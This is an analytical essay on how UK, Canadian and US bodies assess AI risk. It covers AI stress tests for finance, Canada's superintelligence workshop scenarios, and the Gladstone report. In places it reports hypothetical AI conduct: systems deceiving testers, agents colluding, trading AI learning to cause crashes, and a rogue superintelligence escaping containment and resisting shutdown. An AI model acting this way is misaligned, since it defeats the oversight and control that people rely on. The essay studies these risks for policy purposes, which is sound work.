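The Government Office for Science leaves departments to judge whether a policy has failed in one of its scenarios. Financial regulators use a stricter kind of stress test, in which they calculate a loss in pounds and compare it with a pass mark. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, called for such tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. By early December the Bank of England had scheduled a test of AI-related disruption to financial services for 2027, but had not decided whether to test an AI-driven market crash.

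An AI-driven financial crash might reach the catastrophic band, the top of the national impact scale, even if it killed nobody. That band starts at tens of billions of pounds, and a recession that reduced British output by 1% for a year would cost about £30 billion.

### What the MPs heard and concluded

The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry in February 2025, and Parliament published the committee's report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January 2026. By then more than three-quarters of British financial firms used AI, including for insurance claims and credit assessments, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*. The MPs accused the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially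 serious harm. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said she was not confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident.

Some of the evidence for this criticism came from the regulators. According to UK Parliament's transcript of a hearing in October 2025, committee member John Grady asked them whether they had done any contingency planning for an AI-driven crash. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, mentioned no such plan. He said the Bank had run a stress test of the whole financial system, which was not about AI, and could "definitely" apply an AI scenario to a future one.

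Hall thought it was too early for new rules, because the AI that firms had adopted did not yet threaten the financial system. Jessica Rusu of the FCA added that regulators who had written detailed rules at the start would already be rewriting them. Her colleague David Geale doubted that the FCA could spot a single piece of bad data inside a firm's model. It would instead look for unexpected results and hold the firm's managers responsible.

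Chris Coghlan, another member, said this reminded him of 2007, when he had audited an investment bank's models of complex mortgage investments without understanding them, a year before the market collapsed. Hall replied that the firms with the worst losses had assumed that borrowers in different parts of the United States would not all get into trouble at once, and hadn't realised how much depended on that assumption. An AI model might contain a similar weakness, which would matter only when conditions changed.

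The MPs' three main demands were that the Bank and the FCA "conduct AI-specific stress testing", that the FCA publish practical guidance on consumer protection and accountability by the end of 2026, and that the Treasury designate the main AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the same date. Designation would let financial regulators oversee these companies' services to the industry. The Financial Policy Committee had asked for new measures on such suppliers in 2021, and the rules were ready in November 2024, but the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

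### From falling prices to a crisis

The Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, explained how AI could contribute to a crisis in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Its central point is that every firm can manage its own risks sensibly and the system can still fail, because no firm takes account of what happens when all of them act alike. A crisis could develop in five steps:

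1. Many firms rely on the same few models or sets of data, or build similar models of their own. They end up with similar investments, and some of them borrow heavily to buy more.
2. An event occurs that is unlike anything in the models' training data, and prices fall.
3. The models react in the same way and sell at the same time. Firms that invested borrowed money may have to sell as well, however low the price.
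4. These sales push prices down further, so firms that never used AI also lose money, and some of them have to sell too.
5. Banks make losses and lend less. Households and businesses find it harder or more expensive to borrow.

Hall told the MPs that this could happen even if the models were excellent. Successful models would attract more and more traders until most relied on one approach. He compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after Russia defaulted on its debts. The fund's estimates of what its investments were worth were still right, but its positions were far too large to survive a period when prices moved away from those estimates.

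A supplier's failure could also cause a crisis. If many banks use the same AI model to serve customers and it stops working, they might be unable to make urgent payments or switch suppliers quickly. At the hearing Bobby Dean, an MP on the committee, cited a figure of 90% for the share of British banks that relied on AI from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Tom Mutton of the Bank said it was hard to separate an AI model from the cloud computing and data that usually came with it. A bank with two AI models could therefore still depend on a single cloud company.

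The Bank's analysis also covers lending mistakes. If many lenders use a model with the same hidden error, they will all underestimate the same risk, as many did before the 2008 crisis. Trading systems that act more independently could, for instance, learn that they make more money in a crisis and act to cause one.

AI could also make markets safer. Better use of data might help firms avoid the large, risky positions that lead to forced sales, and investment managers who tailor portfolios to each client might make investors' holdings less alike. The Bank did not estimate which effects would be stronger.

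### Trading software and language models

The Bank of England uses "AI" for everything from decades-old statistical methods to LLMs, and the routes to a crisis involve different technologies:

| Route to a crisis | Older AI and trading software | LLMs and other generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trading models that sell together | The main technology in 2025: decision trees and some neural networks, mostly built in-house | Some investment managers use it to find patterns in material such as social media posts |
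| Shared errors in lending and insurance | Decision trees at some lenders; AI models widely used to price insurance | A possible future use |
| Failure of a supplier | Firms may run their own models on rented cloud computers | The most direct route, since firms usually rent LLMs from outside companies to write code and find information |
| Cyberattack or fraud | Attackers could corrupt the data used to train a model | Attackers can write convincing personal messages, make deepfakes or trick a firm's chatbot into revealing secrets |

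In 2025, the risk of a crash caused by automated selling came mainly from older software. Trading firms that used neural networks generally kept a person involved in decisions, partly because the models can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar markets. Across the financial industry, firms described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. Firms that build their own models are also less likely to share the same flaw, though similar designs and data could lead them to sell at the same time.

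This distinction was less clear by late 2026, because firms were giving more work to AI agents. In November the Bank warned that agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### How a financial stress test works

To stress-test banks, regulators choose a severe but plausible shock, such as a recession with falling share prices. They apply the same shock to every bank, calculate each bank's losses and check whether it still has enough capital. Capital is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. The Bank of England regularly does this for large banks, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) includes individual banks' results from that year's test.

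In this invented example, a bank has £100 billion of assets, with £80 billion in loans and £20 billion in shares and bonds. It has £10 billion of capital and needs capital worth at least 6% of its assets to pass the test. (Real tests give riskier assets more weight.) In the shock, the shares and bonds lose 10% of their value and borrowers fail to repay £1 billion. Then AI trading systems at other firms all sell, and the shares and bonds lose another 10% of their original value.

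| | Before the shock | After the shock | After the AI selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | £80bn | £79bn | £79bn |
| Shares and bonds | £20bn | £18bn | £16bn |
| Total assets | £100bn | £97bn | £95bn |
| Capital | £10bn | £7bn | £5bn |
| Capital as a share of assets | 10% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Result | – | Pass | Fail |

The bank survives the original shock but not other firms' reaction to it. It would need £5.7 billion of capital to pass, so it is £0.7 billion short. The regulator can also work backwards to find the smallest second fall that would make the bank fail, which is about 6.3%. A narrative worst case could describe the same crash vividly without showing which banks would fail or how much capital they would need to survive.

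However, the result is only as reliable as the assumption about the second fall. If the regulator had assumed 5% instead of 10%, the bank would have passed. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, because AI agents have not yet traded on a large scale through a severe crisis. The test also does not estimate how likely the scenario is. Nor does it cover who should take charge during the emergency, which a good narrative can.

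Testing banks one at a time would miss the second fall unless regulators added it themselves. The Bank has therefore developed a "system-wide exploratory scenario" to study how banks, funds and insurers would affect one another. Robinson's *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* reported that the first of these exercises found an extreme shock could cause "a jump to illiquidity" in sterling corporate bonds, meaning that investors might suddenly struggle to find buyers. Hall had this exercise in mind when he suggested an AI scenario to the MPs.

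### The regulators' replies

Parliament published the three replies on 16 April 2026 in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). All three bodies denied that they were waiting to see what happened, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

The Bank gave the fullest answer on stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that such tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was studying a range of possible economic outcomes from AI, which would inform its stress tests, and was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would move together. These simulations could eventually supply the figure that the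 worked example had to assume.

The Treasury replied that existing rules required firms to manage AI risks. It was gathering evidence on critical third parties and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA also pointed to its existing rules, including a duty to consumers and a system that makes senior managers personally accountable. It described its work with firms that want to experiment with AI, and a review of how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s.

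These rules are better suited to a firm that treats its customers badly than to a market crash, because the firms could all sell on the same morning even if every manager fulfilled their duties.

The phrase "wait and see" was unfair to the Bank's research, which had been under way for years, but it reasonably described the regulators' approach to new requirements. Breeden defended that approach on the grounds that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, though she also wrote that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". A system-wide exercise takes a long time to design and run, so regulators who wait until the danger is visible may get their results too late. Hedgeweek reported that Breeden went further in June, saying that AI agents might need dedicated regulation because continuous human oversight could become harder to maintain.

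### The tests run or planned by late 2026

The Bank had not completed an AI-specific stress test by early December 2026, but AI had become part of several exercises:

| Exercise | Timing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation by an industry and regulators' group | October 2026 | Disruption to a global cloud computing provider |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Planned for December 2026 | How authorities coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI |
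| Cyber and operational resilience stress test | 2027 | A frontier AI scenario |
| System-wide exercise on private markets | Under way, due to finish in 2027 | A global recession, in which AI companies also lose value |
| Next system-wide exercise | Undecided | AI is one of several options |

The 2027 resilience test comes closest to what the MPs requested. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) explains that the test will examine how individual firms and the wider industry respond to disruption and restore their services. The most useful measure is therefore time, such as how many hours customers go without payments, rather than capital. Firms have reason to take the test seriously, since 88% of those that responded to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

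The committee had asked for tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", but a test of service disruption covers only part of that. The Bank might examine automated selling in its next system-wide exercise, but people familiar with the discussions said it had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

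### The separate risk from borrowing to build AI

The Bank of England is also worried about companies' borrowing to build data centres and other AI infrastructure. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy that chip maker's chips. Such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another.

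This danger would exist even if no bank used AI. If AI companies earn less than investors expect, their shares could fall and some borrowers might be unable to repay their debts, just as they might after a failed property boom. The main cause would be disappointing profits, whereas the Treasury Committee was concerned about financial firms' growing use of AI. The two problems call for different safeguards: stricter lending for the debts, and better controls on trading software for systems that sell together.

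The private-markets exercise tests the investment risk, since its scenario assumes that AI companies lose value and AI development slows. It should not count as the test of AI trading that the MPs wanted. But the two risks could occur together, because a sudden fall in AI shares might set off automated selling. Separate tests would then underestimate banks' losses.

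## Canada's national security scenarios for advanced AI

In March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss how advanced AI might affect national security by 2030. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted the one-day meeting with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Three of the meeting's five scenarios assume that superintelligence will exist by 2030, and in the worst of these it destroys humanity. The scenarios do not include calculated losses or a pass mark, as a financial regulator's would.

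The same office's list of AI risks from May 2023 included nothing similar. By 2025, Canadian officials were clearly willing to discuss much worse outcomes. The change was smaller than the two documents suggest, though, because officials wrote the first and think-tank researchers wrote the second.

### Whose scenarios they were

*AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's 2026 summary of the day, describes the participants as security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of the AI industry. They all received a background paper in advance. They discussed the scenarios in separate groups, then ended the day with a joint session. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation, led two of the groups.

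The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This helps intelligence officials speak openly, but it also means readers can't tell whether a remark came from an official, a scientist or an AI company employee.

The summary gives the opinions of its two writers, who both worked at CIGI at the time of the workshop. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily reflect all their views or those of their employers. The summary is not a statement of Canadian policy, although the Privy Council Office's name is on the title page.

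The writers nonetheless present their main conclusion, that governments must prepare for superintelligence, as the workshop's "overarching finding". The one-day workshop was likely to lead participants to that conclusion, because the background paper had already set out the scenarios and five of the seven group discussions in the summary were about superintelligence.

### Five scenarios out of thirty

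Cass-Beggs and da Mota began with three uncertainties. AI's abilities could follow five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to control the resulting systems. The most advanced AI could belong to many developers, two rivals, or one company or state. Together, these make 30 combinations.

In Britain, experts voted for the futures they found most diverse and interesting. The Canadian organisers deliberately favoured extreme ones, on the grounds that these are harder to deal with and that governments usually neglect them. ("ASI" in the last scenario stands for artificial superintelligence.)

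| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main threats to security |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and very widely used | Criminals and terrorists use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons; cheap autonomous weapons spread |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but not all | Accidents in defence, finance or air traffic control; arms races; people gradually lose their say in decisions |
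| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Catastrophic war between the companies or states that control them |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Lasting global tyranny by whoever controls it |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction |

The writers gave no probabilities, but they doubted three of the five scenarios. They called the lack of progress in AI Stall "highly unrealistic" and included it only as a lower limit. They also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could control a superintelligence that arrived so soon, as Hypercompetition and Hyperpower both require. That leaves Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI, so their reasoning implies that the arrival of superintelligence by 2030 would probably end in disaster.

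Their reasoning depends mainly on the state of research into controlling AI. They cite experts who admit they don't yet know how to control much more capable systems, and studies in which existing models deceived their testers. They also mention possible solutions, such as using weaker but trustworthy AI to check stronger AI, or building systems that give advice but cannot act by themselves. They doubt that any of these will be ready in time, but forecasts about research have often been wrong, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

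The lower scenarios quickly became outdated. In Precarious Precipice, agents in 2030 complete coding and engineering tasks that take an expert several hours or days. METR's estimate of this task length for public models in November 2026 was already up to 27 hours. The starting point of AI Stall is unclear, because the summary's tables compare AI in 2030 with AI in 2025, while its text compares it with AI in 2026. The choice of year makes a large difference, because METR's longest estimate was only about an hour in the month the workshop met.

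### What the groups were afraid of

The group that considered the AI Stall scenario thought that wider use of AI alone would transform national security. If many organisations relied on the same AI system, its failure could affect them all at once. Unemployed and angry people would also have better tools for crime or political violence. AI is weakest in this scenario, but a hospital or police force could prepare for much of it now.

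In Precarious Precipice, a country can fall behind its rivals by adopting AI too slowly, or become dangerously dependent by adopting it too fast. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that no country can keep to a sensible pace on its own, because its competitors may not. Participants worried that people would forget how to do essential work by hand. Some expected AI agents to collude with each other, as hundreds did in one of the incidents the British AI minister described to Parliament in September 2026.

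The discussion of Hyperpower covered nuclear war as much as tyranny. Several participants thought that a rival might strike first to stop one country from gaining permanent dominance. They added that it might do so merely because it believed that someone had built a superintelligence. On this view, a false or exaggerated announcement by an AI company could be dangerous.

Two groups considered the same technology under different owners. When the United States controlled it, participants debated whether it might solve many of the world's problems. When China controlled it, nobody identified any benefit, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Participants regarded the United States as an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some answered that they would hope to stay on good terms with the Americans.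 The writers were less trusting, and suggested that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if several military powers shared control of a superintelligence.

As a last resort in the Rogue ASI scenario, governments would isolate or destroy the data centre running the system. If it had already escaped, they might have to shut down the internet and every computer it could have infected. Participants also discussed destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. They proposed stockpiles, paper archives, isolated networks and citizen defence brigades, partly modelled on Cold War planning for life after a nuclear attack.

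A false alarm could therefore kill a great many people. Planning such a shutdown requires knowing what evidence would justify it and who could order it. In the closing session, one participant asked for objective measures and milestones, with a response ready for each. The Lords committee made much the same request in 2024 when it asked for warning indicators, and the workshop did not produce any either.

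### Preparing for everything at once

Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments start preparing immediately for the hardest cases, including the possibility that a company or state builds superintelligence within five years. They argue that the consequences would be so large that ignoring that possibility would be irresponsible even if the chance were only 5%, a figure they use as an illustration and not an estimate.

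The paper divides possible measures into two groups. "No regrets" measures would help in most scenarios, and include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, defending computer systems and restricting access to the equipment for making biological agents. "Necessary bets" would matter mainly in one scenario. An example is an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. Governments would normally prepare such bets and wait to carry them out. The paper calls for governments to carry out both kinds of measures as soon as possible, because AI could advance too suddenly for a late start.

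The 5% argument, like the comparison with fire insurance in the House of Lords debate, is convincing for cheap measures but much less so for expensive ones that might not work. The paper calls the costs of acting now "relatively modest" but does not estimate them.

Some of the bets also conflict. The recommendation for AI Stall is to remove regulations that slow adoption, while the suggestion for Precarious Precipice is to set international limits on adoption. Competition law could stop one company from becoming a Hyperpower, but it would leave more companies competing, which is how Hypercompetition begins. Several of the measures apply only "if needed", so a government could draft them without putting them into force, but it would still have to decide which scenario to act on first.

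### The inventory of May 2023

The Privy Council Office's earlier document, an AI Risk Inventory, came from its Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The two-page inventory was unclassified but restricted to official use, and became public as an exhibit in Canada's inquiry into foreign interference. The analysts consulted academics, companies, other departments and Canada's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

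The first page covered risks that would exist even if nobody intended harm. AI would displace workers and produce biased results. A few companies controlled the main models, which nobody could reliably test, and society might come to depend on a "brittle and fragile" technology. Regulators would continue to fall behind.

The second page lists five things that hostile states, extremists or criminals would "almost certainly" use AI to do:

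- create and spread disinformation and deepfakes
- improve cyberattacks
- strengthen their armed forces
- develop and spread weapons, including chemical and biological ones
- target people and keep them under surveillance

The analysts did not rank these threats or estimate how many people each might harm. They noted that AI might not overcome every obstacle to making a chemical or biological weapon, and that they could not tell whether it would help cyber attackers or defenders more, which was still unclear in 2026.

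The Canadian analysts were bolder about the pace of progress. They saw "a likelihood of unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that would lead to "moments of strategic surprise". Nine months later the Lords committee called such leaps only "a realistic possibility". But the Canadian analysts did not describe what might follow a leap. The closest they came to describing a loss of control was a warning that unpredictable autonomous weapons could cause accidents or escalate a conflict.

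| | Inventory, May 2023 | Workshop summary, from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Government intelligence analysts | Two think-tank researchers, after a day with officials and others |
| Main danger | People who use AI to do harm, and unreliable systems | The same, plus AI that pursues its own goals |
| Period | None given | To 2030 |
| Sudden leaps | Likely, with no description of the result | The basis of three of the five scenarios |
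| Worst outcome | Serious damage to security, democracy and prosperity | Human extinction |
| Response | None proposed | Immediate preparation and international agreements |

The biggest change is in the role of AI. In 2023 it was a tool or a faulty product, whereas the later summary warns that in the case of a rogue superintelligence, "the AI is the enemy". The Privy Council Office helped to organise the workshop and evidently considered this worth a day of its officials' time, but that does not mean it endorsed the conclusion. The two documents also had different purposes, and an inventory of threats would have looked milder than a set of deliberately extreme scenarios even if the same people had written both.

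### Everyday harms in 2035

The government's own published scenarios are much less dramatic. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026, has four, with comics and short stories set around 2035:

- In **AI everywhere all at once**, devices constantly collect data about people and make decisions about them. A school dashboard tells parents how much their child fidgets.
- In **Wired for connection**, people let AI agents manage their friendships, and some prefer AI companions to human partners.
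- In **Algorithms in the shadows**, organisations rush to adopt unreliable AI. Landlords' software rejects a tenant without an explanation, and hikers get hurt after following an AI's advice about bears.
- In **Automation's ripples and riptides**, AI transforms most jobs without fully automating them. Some companies dismiss their staff and then have to ask them to return.

Policy Horizons Canada hardly considers catastrophe. It compares a possible AI failure to the Chernobyl nuclear accident, but only for its effect on public trust. The largest single disaster it describes is in a fictional news post, in which a faulty software update shuts down more than a million robots worldwide. The post mentions no deaths, but the failure could cost the global economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Canada has about 2% of the world economy. If the total were $300 billion and Canada bore a proportionate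 share, it would lose about $6 billion, one level below "catastrophic" on the British scale.

The foresight team may have considered catastrophe possible even though its scenarios omit it. Its colleagues had led two of the groups in Ottawa, and it presents its scenarios as a complement to other work on AI across government. The scenarios are useful for thinking about the slow harms that British officials would class as chronic risks. But someone who read only these scenarios would not learn that security officials had discussed worse outcomes.

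### Superintelligence in Parliament

More than 30 members of parliament (MPs) and senators backed a campaign against superintelligence in 2026, days before the government released its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They supported ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which describes protection from superintelligence as "a national security priority" and calls for Canada to negotiate an international ban with ways to verify compliance. Supporters included the Liberals Judy Sgro and Steven Guilbeault and the Conservatives Joël Godin and Arnold Viersen. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs, who probably make up much of the total.

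This was largely a response to lobbying, and the statement does not mention the Ottawa workshop. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the statement, briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) also credits the group's work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings on the subject. The support is real, but it shows more about how MPs respond to a strong case for one side than about how they would weigh evidence from both.

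In January 2026, a witness told the House of Commons ethics committee (ETHI) that smarter-than-human AI was the biggest threat to Canadians' safety (ETHI, 2026). Another witness asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

Other committees studied AI more broadly. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, based on a study between February and May 2026, found the evidence on AI's overall effect on jobs inconclusive but warned about entry-level work, surveillance and discrimination. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology was still studying AI in strategic industries that June (*Evidence*, 2026). Legree's *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (2026) reports that by December so many inquiries were under way that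 MPs from several parties were interested in a permanent committee on AI.

### What ministers have said

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, has usually answered questions about superintelligence by describing safety funding. A member of the ethics committee asked him whether Canada would work with other countries to avoid being "overtaken in the race for artificial superintelligence", a race that ControlAI's supporters want to stop. With time running out, Solomon cited $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute and its work with Yoshua Bengio, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He did not say whether Canada would seek an agreement.

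In September Solomon again avoided a direct answer when asked whether AI posed an existential risk, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). "We take all the risks seriously," he said. The same day he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The workshop summary mentions safe-by-design AI as one possible solution to the control problem.

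The prime minister, Mark Carney, came closer to the summary's main recommendation. That week he proposed an international "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Such a board could share warnings and set common standards, but Carney did not propose giving it the power to prohibit a dangerous system.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said on a panel with Solomon that a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction was a "gut vibe check", not a mathematical result, and that it misled the public. He has a commercial interest because his company sells AI, but he is right that nobody can calculate such a figure from past events. His criticism applies less to the workshop, which assigned no probabilities to its scenarios.

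### Planning for AI that other countries build

The government's AI strategy of June 2026 focused mainly on adoption, computing power and reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security argued in Policy Forum Politique (2026), a collection of short expert opinions, that the strategy should have named loss of control, extreme concentration of power, war between great powers and catastrophic misuse as threats to Canadian security, and provided a mandate and a budget for addressing them. He cited the Ottawa workshop and the campaign by MPs and senators.

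Devlen also argued that Canada should plan for human-level AI even though it will not build it. He thought that using this as a reason not to plan "has the logic backwards", because a country that won't control the technology has more reason to influence the rules while it still can. Otherwise, it will have to live with other countries' decisions.

This explains why Canada should want influence, but not how it would get any. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that addressing the worst risks probably requires an agreement between the governments with the leading AI companies, above all the United States and China. If those two countries are unwilling, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want others to prepare an agreement that they could join later. A Meetup notice for a talk based on their report similarly suggests a coalition of "willing middle powers". Such a coalition could develop ways to test models and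 detect violations, but it could not make the United States or China accept them.

The objection is much weaker for emergency planning, where Canada needs no influence. Cities prepare for earthquakes they cannot prevent, and a hospital in Winnipeg would need working backups whether an AI agent attacking it came from California or Ontario. Incident reports, isolated networks and offline records would be within Ottawa's power, and most would also help against ordinary cyberattacks.

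Canadian security experts disagree about whether superintelligence should come first. The forum's three other contributors did not mention it. One of them, Da Mota, co-wrote the workshop summary. He now argues in *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* that the greatest danger is AI's effect on knowledge. An adversary would not have to defeat Canada in battle if it could make Canadians distrust what they know. He wants secure public archives and rules for how institutions adopt AI, so that people can still check a machine's answers.

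## Two reports commissioned by US government departments

Two American reports from 2024 were commissioned by government departments but, like the summary of the Ottawa workshop, did not state government policy. Gladstone AI, a company of four people, warned the State Department that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten humanity with extinction. Researchers at RAND, a large research organisation, told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that AI would mainly make other catastrophes more likely or worse. They saw no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity within 30 years.

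Both teams worried about mostly the same kinds of misuse. They disagreed about loss of control, largely because one had interviewed people who build AI and the other had reviewed published research on six very different hazards.

### How the State Department came to ask

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris began briefing US officials on AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another team's responsibility. The brothers eventually reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered a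 247-page report in February 2024.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) state on the first page of *Defense in Depth* that their views are not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official told CNN the same thing (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*).

### Weaponisation and loss of control

The report concentrates on two dangers. One is weaponisation, in which people use AI, perhaps a model stolen from its American developer, to cause harm on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Egan quotes an example in which someone types a one-line order for an untraceable cyberattack on the North American electricity grid, and the system carries it out well enough to cause a catastrophe.

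Loss of control means that a future system becomes capable enough to escape every human effort to contain it. The argument is that an AI system cannot complete its goal once someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently advanced system would act to prevent people from switching it off. Gladstone thought such systems might be uncontrollable if companies built them with current techniques. It also thought competition made both dangers worse, because the first company to build human-level AI could expect most of the profits and had little immediate reason to spend on safety.

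The phrase "extinction-level threat" describes the most severe outcome in a wide range. Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as risks of catastrophic events "up to and including" human extinction, but their executive summary sets no lower limit. Without a figure such as the British threshold of 1,000 deaths, a reader can't tell how much of Gladstone's concern is about extinction.

### Two hundred conversations

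Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people over 13 months, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, security experts, and staff of cloud computing companies and the leading AI developers. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* says the interviews were about the risks that kept them up at night. Such interviews are a reasonable way to find out what insiders fear, but they poorly measure how common those fears are.

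This limitation matters most where the report discusses whether AI companies could control their own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, points out in *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) that this part relies on the accounts of three people out of about 200. He agrees with most of Gladstone's assessment but thinks it would not persuade an informed sceptic, who could assume that these were the three most worried people. He wants to know what percentage of the others thought their company was unprepared.

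Gladstone also asked experts at the leading companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The report calls these estimates informal and probably biased. The question was also vague. As Mowshowitz noted, the outcome of an election can have global and irreversible effects, so people could still disagree about whether such an incident happened in 2024.

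But interviews can uncover unpublished information. One insider described a major company testing new AI agents with no monitoring or controls, before anyone had a good understanding of what the agents could do. In 2024 this was an anonymous anecdote, but the AI incidents of 2026 made it much more credible.

### A licence to train a model

Gladstone proposed that the government start with temporary safeguards and export controls, then create an agency with the power to license advanced AI. Later steps would include an international agency to check that countries followed the rules. The plan also includes a framework of warning indicators and contingency plans for specific scenarios, both of which would be familiar to British planners. The Lords committee had asked for a framework of warning indicators in the same month.

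The best-known proposal was a legal limit on the computing power a company could use to train a model. Companies would need permission to train and release models above a lower threshold. Regulators would set both limits according to a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to match the best existing system by training one from scratch. In Harris and colleagues' example, the rules keep this time at 18 months for a model equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.

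By a rough calculation, that would require regulators to stop any unlicensed group from running more than about 1,350 of Nvidia's H100 chips together for long. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. To perform that many in 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, a group would need to average about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 1,350 H100s could do this if each managed 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review said Meta alone had 350,000 H100s.

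Better algorithms would make the limit even stricter. If researchers could train the same model with half the computing, the permitted number of chips would fall to about 675. A limit would also encourage companies to look for such methods. Gladstone recognised that limits on computing might eventually become impractical and suggested that the new agency could consider blocking the publication of research on efficiency.

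The report illustrates the idea with several tiers. Mowshowitz supported the structure but wanted much higher thresholds:

| Tier | Example threshold (training operations) | Treatment in the example | Mowshowitz's preferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ | Developers check the model on a standard test, and a score of 70% moves it to Tier 3 | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | A leak of the model's parameters could be a significant risk to national security | Probably 10²⁶ |
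| 4 | 10²⁵ | Too risky to develop for now | At least 10²⁷ |

GPT-4 would have been too risky to develop under these example thresholds, although it was already on sale. Edouard Harris replied that all the thresholds were illustrations, not recommendations, because any fixed number would soon be out of date. His correction was fair, but people were always likely to read the only numbers in the plan as what it proposed, and the dispute over them drew attention away from the idea of licensing.

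Gladstone also wanted the government to urgently consider a ban on publishing the parameters of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked TIME whether open-source developers would then move to Europe. He considered a legal limit on training "extremely unlikely" without an outside shock.

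### What Congress asked for

The RAND assessment began with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which both parties in Congress supported in December 2022. The Act instructs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the worst risks to humanity.

Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and a global catastrophic risk as the chance of "events or incidents consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The first definition is narrower than the usual one, which also includes humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. If an AI system ruled over a surviving population for ever, that would count only as a global catastrophe under American law.

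Congress gave examples of threats, including pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes. It did not name AI, but it included "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The U.S. Code also requires the report to Congress to cover even very unlikely threats and to forecast, in words and numbers, any significant rise or fall in the overall risk over the next ten years.

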